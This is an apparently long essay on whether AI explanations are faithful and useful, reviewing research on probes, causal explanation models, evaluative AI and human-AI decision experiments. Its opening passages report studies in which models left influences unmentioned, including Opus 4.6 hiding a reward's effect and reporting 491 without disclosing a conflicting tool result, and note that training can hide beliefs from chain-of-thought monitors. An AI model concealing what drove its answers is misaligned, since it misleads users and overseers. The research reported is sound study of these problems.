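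None of the 465 NLA descriptions mentioned a hint, and judges that read them gained at most 8% over their floor in deciding whether the hint had caused the answer. But the activations contained information that these general descriptions left out. A linear probe built for this one question, using the same activations, separated the two kinds of case with a score of 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on the other, where guessing gives 0.5. On Gemma the probe scored 0.87 and 0.76, and again no description mentioned the hint. These are small models, and Denamganaï read the descriptions at only one position, so an NLA for a larger model might do better.

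Anthropic's case studies show similar omissions in a much larger model. Opus 4.6 never mentioned the reward that made it choose even numbers. In another test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model had to use the tool, but it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An analysis of its internal features indicated that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer more than on the tool's result. A user would reasonably have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

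Written accounts sometimes reveal more than the activations do. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model said it suspected it was being tested more often than the NLA measure detected that suspicion, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens missed the relevant part of a long response.

How often a model mentions an influence also depends on its training. Denamganaï cites a theoretical result by Anwar and colleagues that, under idealised conditions, training can change how often a model voices a belief without changing the belief. This is encouraging for developers who want more informative reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues have shown that further training can make a chain of thought more useful to someone monitoring the model. But it also means that a model not mentioning a factor is only weak evidence that the factor played no part.

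### Can people predict the model from its account?

A faithful explanation should help its reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. If a rejection letter gives two late payments as the reason, the applicant will expect the same application without them to be approved, and the bank can test this by giving the model that application.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented clinic to show how such predictions can fail. The clinic must decide which patients with chest pain need to see a cardiologist the same day. At first it adds up points: 1 for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage), 0.5 for being over 65, and −1 for a clear cause outside the heart. Patients with at least 2 points get the appointment. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has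 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result would bring the total to 2.5, so everyone can work out beforehand what the result will change.

The clinic then switches to a chatbot. A doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were normal, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. The reply is sensible, but the doctor can't use it to predict what the chatbot would do. Pafla and colleagues argue that fluent reasons like this shouldn't count as explanations unless people can use them to anticipate, check and correct what the system does.

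Their example is an argument, not a measurement, and a chatbot could give a definite answer to the doctor's question. That answer would still need testing, because nothing in an ordinary chatbot forces its next decision to agree with what it has just written. The points system's decisions always agree with the reasons it gives, because those reasons are the rule it applies.

### Reasons without a mechanism

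All these tests assume that an explanation should report what caused the answer. Someone could object that we rarely ask this of people. When a judge explains a verdict, lawyers examine whether the evidence and the law support it, not what happened in the judge's brain. On this view, a letter that gives good reasons for a refusal explains it, even if the model reached the refusal in some other way.

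People's reports of their own mental processes are unreliable. Šekrst and Geld describe experiments on *choice blindness* in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A later study found that such reports draw on real memories of the decision as well as on misleading feedback. If we accept people's explanations despite these flaws, it seems unfair to demand a full causal history from a language model.

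The objection is right that giving reasons is a separate task from tracing a mechanism. Suppose the letter gives the applicant's debt ratio as 48% and the bank's limit as 45%. The applicant can check both numbers. If they are correct, the refusal was justified under the bank's rules, whatever the activations were. A description of the activations wouldn't show whether the bank had a good reason.

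But a good reason for a decision may not be what determined it. Suppose the model would have approved the same application under a different surname. The letter would still be accurate and the debt ratio would still justify a refusal, but the applicant would not learn about the discrimination. Only a second application with the name changed would reveal it. Šekrst and Geld make a related point about the pragmatist view that an explanation only has to be useful. Plausible reasons don't help someone who wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal.

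When people give a reason for a decision, they also commit to applying it in similar cases, and a model's letter carries no such commitment. A judge who rules on one ground can expect lawyers to cite it in the next case. The bank could make the same commitment by applying its 45% limit to every application, outside the model if necessary. If it then approved someone with a ratio of 48%, the refused applicant could object without knowing how the model works.

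## What the recipient of an explanation needs to be told

A bank can send a refused applicant an accurate letter that doesn't answer the applicant's question. Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He complains that explainable AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, though the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help others.

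### Why this rather than that

The first finding Miller lists is that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They often leave the alternative, which he calls the *foil*, unspoken. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The lack of a stinger is irrelevant, because beetles don't have one either, but it would help someone who had expected "bee". Eight legs also can't explain why the program didn't choose "octopus". It didn't because it can only choose among arthropods.

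The applicant may be asking why the bank didn't approve the loan, why it approved a neighbour with the same income, or why it didn't offer a smaller amount. Recently opened accounts might explain why the bank didn't approve the loan, but they don't explain why it treated the neighbour differently if the neighbour's accounts are just as new.

People also explain selectively, since an event may have countless causes but listeners expect to hear one or two. Listeners prefer causes to statistics, so "the network refuses 80% of people with young accounts" is unsatisfying unless someone also explains why. People explain things in conversation, where the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes and the listener can ask follow-up questions. A LIME chart is selective too, but its contents are chosen by the size of the coefficients, so everyone who asks about the same decision gets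 the same selection.

These findings describe human habits, and Miller acknowledges that cognitive biases influence what people select, so the short causal stories people prefer may still be inaccurate. He also concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, so his findings apply more directly to the applicant than to the compliance officer, who wants to understand the network's general behaviour.

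### Five ways to get a tan

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, turn the idea that explanations are answers into a mathematical model. In their main example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, and her friend Bob asks why. Bob knows two ways she could have got it. Either she was in Rome (A) and it was sunny there (B), or she went to a tanning salon (C):

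tan = (A and B) or C

Three factors that may each be present or absent give eight combinations. Suppose each factor is as likely to be present as absent, independently of the others, so that all eight are equally likely. Bob can see the tan, which rules out three of them. The other five each have a probability of 1/5:

| Situation | In Rome | Sunny in Rome | Salon | Did being in Rome cause the tan? |
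|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each of the five situations implies the tan with certainty, so they all fit Bob's observation equally well, and he can't use any measure of fit to choose between them. If he chose the simplest, he would pick situation 1, where only one thing happened, but he would be wrong if Alice has never been to a salon.

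Alice answers, "Because I was in Rome." In the model, this sentence is true in exactly those situations where being in Rome was an actual cause of the tan. The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would not have happened without it. Being in Rome meets this test in situation 4 but not in situation 5, where the salon would have tanned Alice anyway. Similarly, unit B kept the bank's two-unit network refusing people after someone removed unit A. Harding and colleagues therefore use a broader notion of cause, which also counts a factor that would have made the difference if the other sufficient cause had been absent.

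They call someone who takes a message at face value the *literal listener*. This listener discards every situation in which the message is false and rescales the rest:

P(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × [1 if m is true in w, otherwise 0]

Here w is a situation, m is the message, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Only situations 4 and 5 remain possible, each with probability 1/2. Both include sunshine, so Bob's probability that it was sunny in Rome rises from 3/5 to 1, although Alice never mentioned the weather. His probability that she went to a salon falls from 4/5 to 1/2.

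Much of this information comes from the word "because". If Alice had only mentioned that she was in Rome, Bob could not have ruled out situation 2, and he would have put the chance of sunshine at 2/3. What Bob learns also depends on what he already knows. If he had heard that it rained in Rome all week, only situations 1 and 2 would have been possible before she spoke, and her answer is false in both.

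### Choosing which cause to mention

In situation 5, Alice could truthfully cite Rome, the sunshine or the salon. The model's *speaker* chooses between true answers by considering what the listener will do with them. The listener has a set of possible actions, and the reward R(a, w) of action a depends on the actual situation w. If π(a | m) is the probability that he chooses a after hearing m, the value of the message is

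U(m, w) = Σₐ π(a | m) · R(a, w) − Cost(m)

An explanation takes effort to produce and understand, so people usually leave out causes the listener doesn't need.

Harding and colleagues give the example of a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks why. He thinks it equally likely that such fires require thatch, that they require drought, that they require both, or that either is enough. In fact they require both, so "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are equally true, and each rules out one of the four possibilities. But Bob is deciding whether to replace his roof, so he needs to know whether thatch is a cause. He starts out thinking there is a 3/4 chance that it is. The thatch answer raises this to 1, while the drought answer lowers it to 2/3, which is slightly further from the truth.

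With the rewards in the paper, if Bob never made mistakes, he would replace his roof whenever the probability was above 1/2, so he would replace it after either answer or none. The answers differ in value only because, in the model, listeners sometimes choose badly, and do so more often when the options look closer in value.

Speakers often don't know what decision the listener faces. For such cases, Harding and colleagues assume that he wants to be able to change the outcome, which they represent with a *manipulation game*. The listener picks one factor to change, and his score is the probability, over all the circumstances that might arise, that changing it would change the outcome. Suppose 10% of houses are thatched and there is a drought 60% of the time:

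| Fires require | Score for changing the roof | Score for changing the weather |
|---|---|---|
| both thatch and drought | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| either one | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Suppose droughts are more common than thatched roofs. If a fire requires both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so a helpful speaker mentions the thatch. If either is enough to cause a fire, she mentions the drought. Psychologists have found in experiments that people likewise tend to cite unusual causes when an outcome needed several causes together, and usual ones when a single cause would have been enough.

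But the game doesn't explain why Alice's answer about the tan was a good one. Bob already knows how people get tans, so he knows that the salon is the best thing to change (it scores 0.75, against 0.25 for each of the others), and nothing Alice says can improve his score. The game rewards knowledge of how a system works in general, whereas Alice told him what happened on this occasion, and an applicant usually needs both kinds of information.

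The *pragmatic listener* also considers why the speaker chose this answer over others. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and Charlie is cross. Bob asks Alice why, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was one cause, so a literal listener would learn nothing. But if the forgotten birthday had mattered too, mentioning it would have been more useful, so Bob infers that it didn't matter and that he needn't bring it up when he apologises.

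The value of an explanation is the pragmatic listener's expected reward after hearing it minus their expected reward without it, both calculated for the actual situation. This value is negative if the listener would have done better with no explanation.

The loan can have the same structure as the tan. Suppose the network refuses anyone whose file shows either a missed payment or both young accounts and a high debt ratio. The applicant can't see the file, which may contain errors. Five combinations of these three entries fit the refusal equally well. If the applicant is told "because your accounts are young", two combinations remain. Both include a high debt ratio, so the applicant learns that the file shows one.

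One of those two also contains a missed payment. If the bank's file has one, the letter is still true, but the applicant could wait for the accounts to mature and be refused again. A pragmatic listener is more likely to be misled than a literal one, because they will assume that the bank would have mentioned a missed payment. The letter leads the applicant to do the wrong thing even though the bank knows the network's rule exactly, so the problem doesn't come from a poor surrogate.

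### Whether the facts come first

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks philosophers should focus on the explanatory facts themselves, rather than on how scientists communicate them. He compares studying communication to studying how the atmosphere distorts starlight, which is worth doing because it gives astronomers a clearer view of the stars. On this view, the causes of the tan are the explanation, and they are the same whoever is asking. Alice's choice of words affects only how she reports them.

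Harding and colleagues reply that if "because" expresses causal dependence, many supposed marks of a good explanation follow from how people communicate. If a pigeon pecks at anything red and has just pecked at a scarlet target, both "because it is scarlet" and "because it is red" are true, but the first would lead a listener to think that the pigeon wouldn't peck at crimson. In an old example they discuss, a doctor attributes a fatal road accident to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four describe parts of the same chain of causes, and the best part to cite depends on whether the listeners are police officers deciding whether to open a criminal case or engineers designing the next carriage.

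This explains why people cite some causes and not others, but an explanation must still cite causes, and Harding and colleagues don't suggest otherwise. They discuss a man who takes birth control pills. Someone who knew very little biology might be less surprised that he isn't pregnant after hearing about the pills. But the pills don't explain it, because he wouldn't be pregnant without them either.

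Strevens's view therefore has some force for AI systems. Alice always knows the true situation in these examples, because the model assumes a fully informed speaker. A bank that uses a large neural network may not know what caused a refusal, and no choice of words will make up for that. But a printout of every weight and activation would contain all the causal facts about the network's calculation, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. Harding and colleagues' account is most useful once somebody has established the causes and must decide which to pass on.

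The model is also limited to listeners who already know which factors might matter and are unsure only about their values and how they are connected. An explanation is often most helpful when it introduces a factor the listener had never thought of, a case that Harding and colleagues leave to future work.

### Reaching the model's answer by one's own reasoning

An explanation might also succeed by enabling the recipient to work out what the model will do. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, make this the definition of interpretability and call it *inference equivariance*. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into terms the user understands. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

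h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x))

The user must reach the same answer whether they translate the input and then reason about it, or let the model run and then translate its output. In their example, a model receives two unlabelled features of a picture of a digit, which is always a zero or a one. For one of the zeros, both features are 0 and the model outputs 1. Suppose the first feature is translated as "is a one", the second as "is red" and the output as "is even". Running the model and translating its output gives "even". Translating the input first gives "not a one, not red", from which a person also concludes that the digit is even.

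For the bank, τ might turn "11 months" into "young accounts" and an estimated risk of 50% into "refused". Under this definition, interpretability depends on the person, since a loan officer may be able to predict refusals that baffle an applicant. It is also a matter of degree, because the two routes may agree on some inputs and not on others.

Checking every input is usually impossible. A picture with 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. Barbiero and colleagues propose describing inputs by a small number of concepts that preserve everything relevant to the task. Four yes-or-no concepts leave only 16 cases to check. A translated label must also apply to the same objects as the original label. Translating both values of the first feature as "is a one" would break this rule.

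Unlike fidelity, inference equivariance tests what a person can predict, so a surrogate that nobody can follow would fail it. But it still measures fit, now between the person's reasoning and the model's outputs. Someone who computes a + b + c by adding a and b first will correctly predict every answer of a network that adds b and c first.

Largely the same team accepts this in a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that being able to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)". They make the compression into concepts and the sound translation separate requirements, and add that the model must have a form the user can reason with. For someone who can only think in weighted sums, the model would have to be a weighted sum. They hypothesise that these conditions are sufficient.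 The requirement about form favours readable models, of the kind Rudin recommends, over a black box with an explanation attached.

### Letting the recipient investigate

Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) argue in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* that no statement or image is an explanation by itself, because explaining is an activity in which the user takes part. They think it is a mistake for the user to wait for an explanation, as everyone in these accounts does. Their model is Peirce's abduction, which they read as an extended investigation in which a person settles on the most plausible explanation of something surprising, then keeps testing it against new cases.

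This is broader than the reading that leaves testing to later stages of inquiry. Hoffman and colleagues assembled their version from writings that span decades, and Peirce scholars may object to the label, but the practical advice doesn't depend on it. Most XAI methods explain one decision at a time, which doesn't help users learn where a system works well and where it fails. Hoffman and colleagues recommend tools that let users explore those boundaries and share what they discover. An applicant with such a tool could enter older accounts, then a lower debt ratio, and see which change led to an approval. They base this recommendation on psychological theory and don't test it in an experiment.

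In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that systems often shouldn't recommend anything. He imagines two friends with equally good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people to choose, only three preferred Bluster, though this shows which friend people like, not which would help them more.

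Miller calls the Prudence-like approach *evaluative AI*. He sketches a program for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible conditions to three without ranking them. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma. The program then lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location on the back, its colour, the scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can examine the other two in the same way before deciding.

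He bases part of his case on a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A system that gives evidence only for its own recommendation doesn't help them with that search.

One way to calculate such evidence is the *weight of evidence*, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used to build a working version:

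woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive value means that fact x supports hypothesis h, and a negative value means that x counts against h. Suppose 40% of borrowers who default have young accounts, compared with 20% of those who repay. Young accounts then have a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, for the hypothesis that the applicant will default. If 30% of those who default and 60% of those who repay have a clean payment record, a clean record has a weight of about −0.69. The loan officer would see that the two facts are equally strong evidence in opposite directions.

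In experiments by Le and colleagues, people without special training judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those who saw the evidence for all three options made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it. They followed wrong predictions less often, but also relied slightly less on correct ones.

Evaluative AI changes what is being explained. It gives a loan officer balanced evidence about borrowers to help judge whether this person will repay, but that evidence won't tell the applicant why the bank refused. Miller recommends the approach only for decisions that are important and infrequent enough for someone to spend time on them. He concedes that it takes more mental effort, and that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too.

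Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, want users to be able to dispute the evidence as well. They represent every fact and hypothesis as an argument with an initial weight between 0 and 1, and specify which arguments support or attack others. A program then calculates each argument's strength, taking into account the arguments for and against it, and ranks the hypotheses. In a simplified medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add an argument and see how the ranking changes.

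No one has yet tried this proposal on users. Yin and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing ways of calculating strength keep the ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly. Miller also warned that people may fixate on whichever option a system marks as most likely, and a ranking brings back some of that risk.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

The model by Harding and colleagues depends on Alice wanting Bob to do well. A bank may care more about avoiding complaints than about the applicant doing well. If we replace the applicant's rewards with the bank's, the same calculation selects the letter most likely to make the applicant give up. The applicant's habit of reading meaning into omissions then harms them.

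Even a well-meaning explanation can mislead. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a bump threw the car off the road. People understand such events in terms of how the system represented its surroundings, what led to that representation, and what else affected the outcome. If an explanation omits one of these, they tend to fill the gap themselves. Someone who hears only that the car was speeding might conclude that its software disregards speed limits.

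Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it gives the recipient a *coherent* picture of the system, meaning that a reasonable search turns up no observations that contradict it. They don't require the explanation to be correct, because people can rarely check that directly. This is realistic, but it makes success depend on how thoroughly people search. An applicant who sees only one decision will hardly ever find a contradiction, so almost any plausible letter explaining that decision would pass.

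There is some evidence that explanations of recommendations do persuade. Miller mentions research in which people became overconfident in their decisions even when the explanations contained no useful information. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had different kinds of help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people required before they said yes:

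c = −½ · [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

The threshold c is calculated from the shares of real and false themes a person accepted, with each share converted into a position on a bell curve. A lower c means that the person required less evidence. Compared with people who worked alone, c was 0.19 lower for those who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. It was only 0.09 lower for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but the recommendations lowered their thresholds no less than other people's.

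A lower threshold isn't always worse. People who worked alone were very cautious and would have missed many real themes, so the recommendations moved people towards a more neutral standard. Whether that helps depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the forensic work that Benk and Miller have in mind, accepting a false match may mean accusing an innocent person. Designers should worry that the explanations accompanied a change in people's standards but no significant improvement in their ability to tell true from false.

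The bank could check its letters for the same problem. It could send some applicants the real explanation and others a fluent letter with no information in it, then ask both groups to predict the network's decision on several altered applications. If the applicants who got the real explanation were more confident than the others but no better at predicting, the explanation would have been persuasive but not informative.

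## Judging an explanation by the decisions it improves

The bank could run a similar trial on its loan officers and count how many good decisions they make with the real explanation, with the empty one and with no explanation. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that the value of an explanation is how much it improves someone's decisions. They also want researchers to work out, before any trial, how much improvement is possible.

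### The most that information can be worth

Guo and colleagues base their method on decision theory. In a decision problem, a person chooses from a set of *actions* without knowing which of a set of possible *states* the world is in. Each state has a probability, and a *utility function* u(a, s) gives the score for taking action a when the state is s. Anything the person can look at before choosing is a *signal*, including the input, the network's prediction and the explanation.

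In their main example, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. No biopsy scores 0.5 either way, because nobody then finds out whether the disease was there. Suppose 30% of patients have it. Performing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.3 on average and performing none scores 0.5, so a physician who knows nothing about individual patients can't do better than 0.5. One who always knew the truth would score

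0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

No explanation can therefore add more than 0.15, however good it is.

Real signals are worth less than knowing the truth. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients have suspicious scans, and that 24 of those 30 have the disease, along with six of the other 70. The best policy is to biopsy only the patients with suspicious scans. It earns 24 points for those 30 patients and half a point for each of the other 70, a total of 59, or 0.59 per patient. The scan is worth 0.09 per patient.

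The general formula is

R_V = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

where v is what the signal V shows in a particular case. R_V is the score of an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal occurs with each state, updates the probabilities correctly and always picks the best action. Nobody who sees only V can beat it on average. The value of the signal is R_V − R_∅, where R_∅ is the best score without any signal.

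### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that explanations are worth nothing to this ideal reasoner. Write X for the input, Ŷ for the network's prediction and Z for an explanation computed from the two. Then

R_(X, Ŷ, Z) = R_(X, Ŷ)

Someone with the scan, the prediction and unlimited computing power could work out the explanation themselves, so learning it would not rule out any state that the scan and prediction left open. By the same argument, the prediction would add nothing for such a person if they had everything the network used.

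Explanations of this kind can therefore help only because people use information imperfectly. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Some people perceive the input imprecisely, as when a tired physician misses a shadow on a scan, and an explanation that points to the shadow makes the information easier to extract. Others hold reasonable beliefs but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge whether to follow the prediction. A person who knows nothing about how inputs, predictions and diseases are related has no basis for judging an explanation and gains only if it more or less states the answer.

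The proof is less relevant when the unknown state concerns the network. A refused applicant who is deciding whether to wait until their accounts are older needs to know how the network would treat the changed application. LIME queries the network on thousands of variants, so its chart can contain information that no one could derive from one form and one refusal. The equation still holds for a reasoner who already knows the whole network and so has no need to ask the bank.

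### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which the biopsy case can illustrate. Suppose physicians without an explanation misread some scans. Of 100 patients, they biopsy 40, of whom 22 have the disease, and score (22 + 30)/100 = 0.52. With an explanation, they score 0.54.

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anyone who ignores the scans | 0.50 |
| Physicians without the explanation | 0.52 |
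| Physicians with the explanation | 0.54 |
| An ideal reasoner with the scans | 0.59 |

- The **theoretical value** is R_X − R_∅, here 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09. It is the most that anyone could gain from the inputs, and it is the same for every explanation method.
- The **human-complementary value** is R_X − R_H, where R_H is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only what the physicians decided. That reasoner would follow their decisions here, because 55% of the patients they chose for biopsy have the disease, so the value is 0.59 − 0.52 = 0.07. It measures what the physicians' judgement has left unused.
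- The **behavioural value** is the physicians' average score with the explanation minus their average score without it, here 0.02. Measuring it takes an experiment that assigns the explanation at random.

A small behavioural value counts against an explanation only when the theoretical and human-complementary values are both large. If the theoretical value is tiny, we can't use the task to judge an explanation. If the human-complementary value is tiny, people already do about as well as the information allows.

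Guo and colleagues applied the first two measures to hospital records and chest X-rays, using heart problems as the disease. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. They also asked how much an ideal reasoner could learn from an explanation alone. Showing a similar past patient was more informative than LIME or SHAP, but every method conveyed much less than the full input. Guo and colleagues derived the physicians' decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports, so this example provides little evidence about how physicians behave.

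The ceiling is also hard to calculate, because every X-ray is different. A naive calculation would let the ideal reasoner memorise the right answer for each one and score perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs and checking the result on separate data. People who look at the original images may notice details that the grouping discarded, so they could in principle beat the calculated maximum. Physicians may also know things about a patient that the network's inputs leave out. To allow for this, Guo and colleagues check whether adding the human decisions to those inputs raises the ideal score, and use the higher figure if it does.

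### What random highlighting achieved

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier experiments. In the first, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In the second, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Guo and colleagues also designed a third task, an audit of a small language model. The decision-maker had to say whether the model's training data had contained toxic comments, and the explanations described up to five features found by a sparse autoencoder.

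| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap of important words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hotel reviews | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to 0.01 | all within −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | all within −0.03 to 0.01 |
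| Model audit | One feature | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Model audit | Five features | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The framework accounts for the difference between the first two experiments. Without help, people judging hotel reviews captured only about a fifth of the value the text made available, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Most of the explanations of book and beer reviews contained almost nothing readers hadn't already used. Guo and colleagues point out that a pilot study without explanations would have shown this in advance.

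The random heatmap highlighted words picked by chance, yet it raised accuracy by 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the real one. (According to the main text, LIME produced the real heatmaps, but the appendix describes highlighting the ten words with the largest weights in a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier.) At face value, choosing the right words added 0.03, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the true contribution could be zero.

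Highlighting of any kind may make people read more slowly, or make them more willing to trust a classifier that is better at the task than they are. Either would raise accuracy without anyone learning why the classifier answered as it did. The random heatmap serves as a control for these effects in a behavioural experiment, much as a random network serves as a control in a dead-salmon test. An experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't separate these effects from the benefit of what the explanation says about the classifier.

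The audit result needs a different caution because Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, as the auditor instead of a person. Its accuracy kept rising up to five features, although the first three contained nearly all the useful information, so it evidently didn't make full use of those three. We don't know whether human auditors would gain 0.04, or anything at all.

Later work by some of the same researchers gives a reason to doubt that language models can stand in for people when testing explanations. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to use explanations to tell human-written posts from AI-written ones. People were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a language model doing the same task was right 76.4% of the time. Testing the explanations only on the language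 model would have made them look far more useful to people than they were.

### What experiments have found overall

The most comprehensive evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between 2020 and mid-2023. People often describe the 370 results as 370 studies. Vaccaro and colleagues express each result as Hedges' g, roughly a difference in performance measured in standard deviations.

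People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations made no significant difference to the second comparison, where g was −0.25 for the 142 results with explanations and −0.21 for the 228 without.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task alone mattered more. In one experiment, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the task was classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. They recommend that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into how to divide the work between people and AI.

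That advice may be premature, because the comparison is mostly between different experiments, with different tasks and participants. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

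No experiment in the collection had varied feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the pattern. But the pattern is plausible, because a physician who sees the outcomes could discover that the network tends to be wrong when its heatmap is scattered over the whole image, and could use that clue without understanding the heatmap. This would also support Guo and colleagues in a dispute with Fok and Weld, who argued that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. A scattered heatmap can be a useful warning even though it doesn't let the physician verify the answer.

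Results from newer experiments differ, partly because the experiments test different things. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the regions that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's accuracy on visual puzzles after they saw the AI's prediction and again after they saw its explanation. After the explanation, accuracy stayed at about 34% when the prediction was wrong and fell from 65% to 62% when it was right.

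In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a better result. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

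But asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases with written reasoning and 75% without, so some of the radiologists' gain may have come from better advice rather than from the explanation. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, but this restriction also removed the cases where help mattered most. In a regression on all the cases that accounted for GPT-4's mistakes, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

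The correctness of the explanation had little influence on whether radiologists followed the diagnosis, and its format mattered more. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification, adopted the first one in 63% to 80% of cases when it was wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a wrong diagnosis adopted it in about 30% of cases.

### Training explanations to improve decisions

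A developer can train a model to write explanations that improve people's decisions. Shu and colleagues did this for spotting AI-written posts. They collected 21,263 decisions from people who had read a post and a short list of things to look for, such as "informal emotive language". They then trained a small program to predict what a reader would decide, and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.6 to write lists that the program predicted would lead readers to the right answer.

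In a randomised trial with 1,277 new participants, people who saw only the post were right 50.2% of the time. Accuracy was 51.2% with explanations from the untrained model and 63.8% with explanations from the model trained on human decisions. When Shu and colleagues trained the model on simulated decisions instead, accuracy was 55.2%. The method also raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7% when people guessed an American politician's party from a speech.

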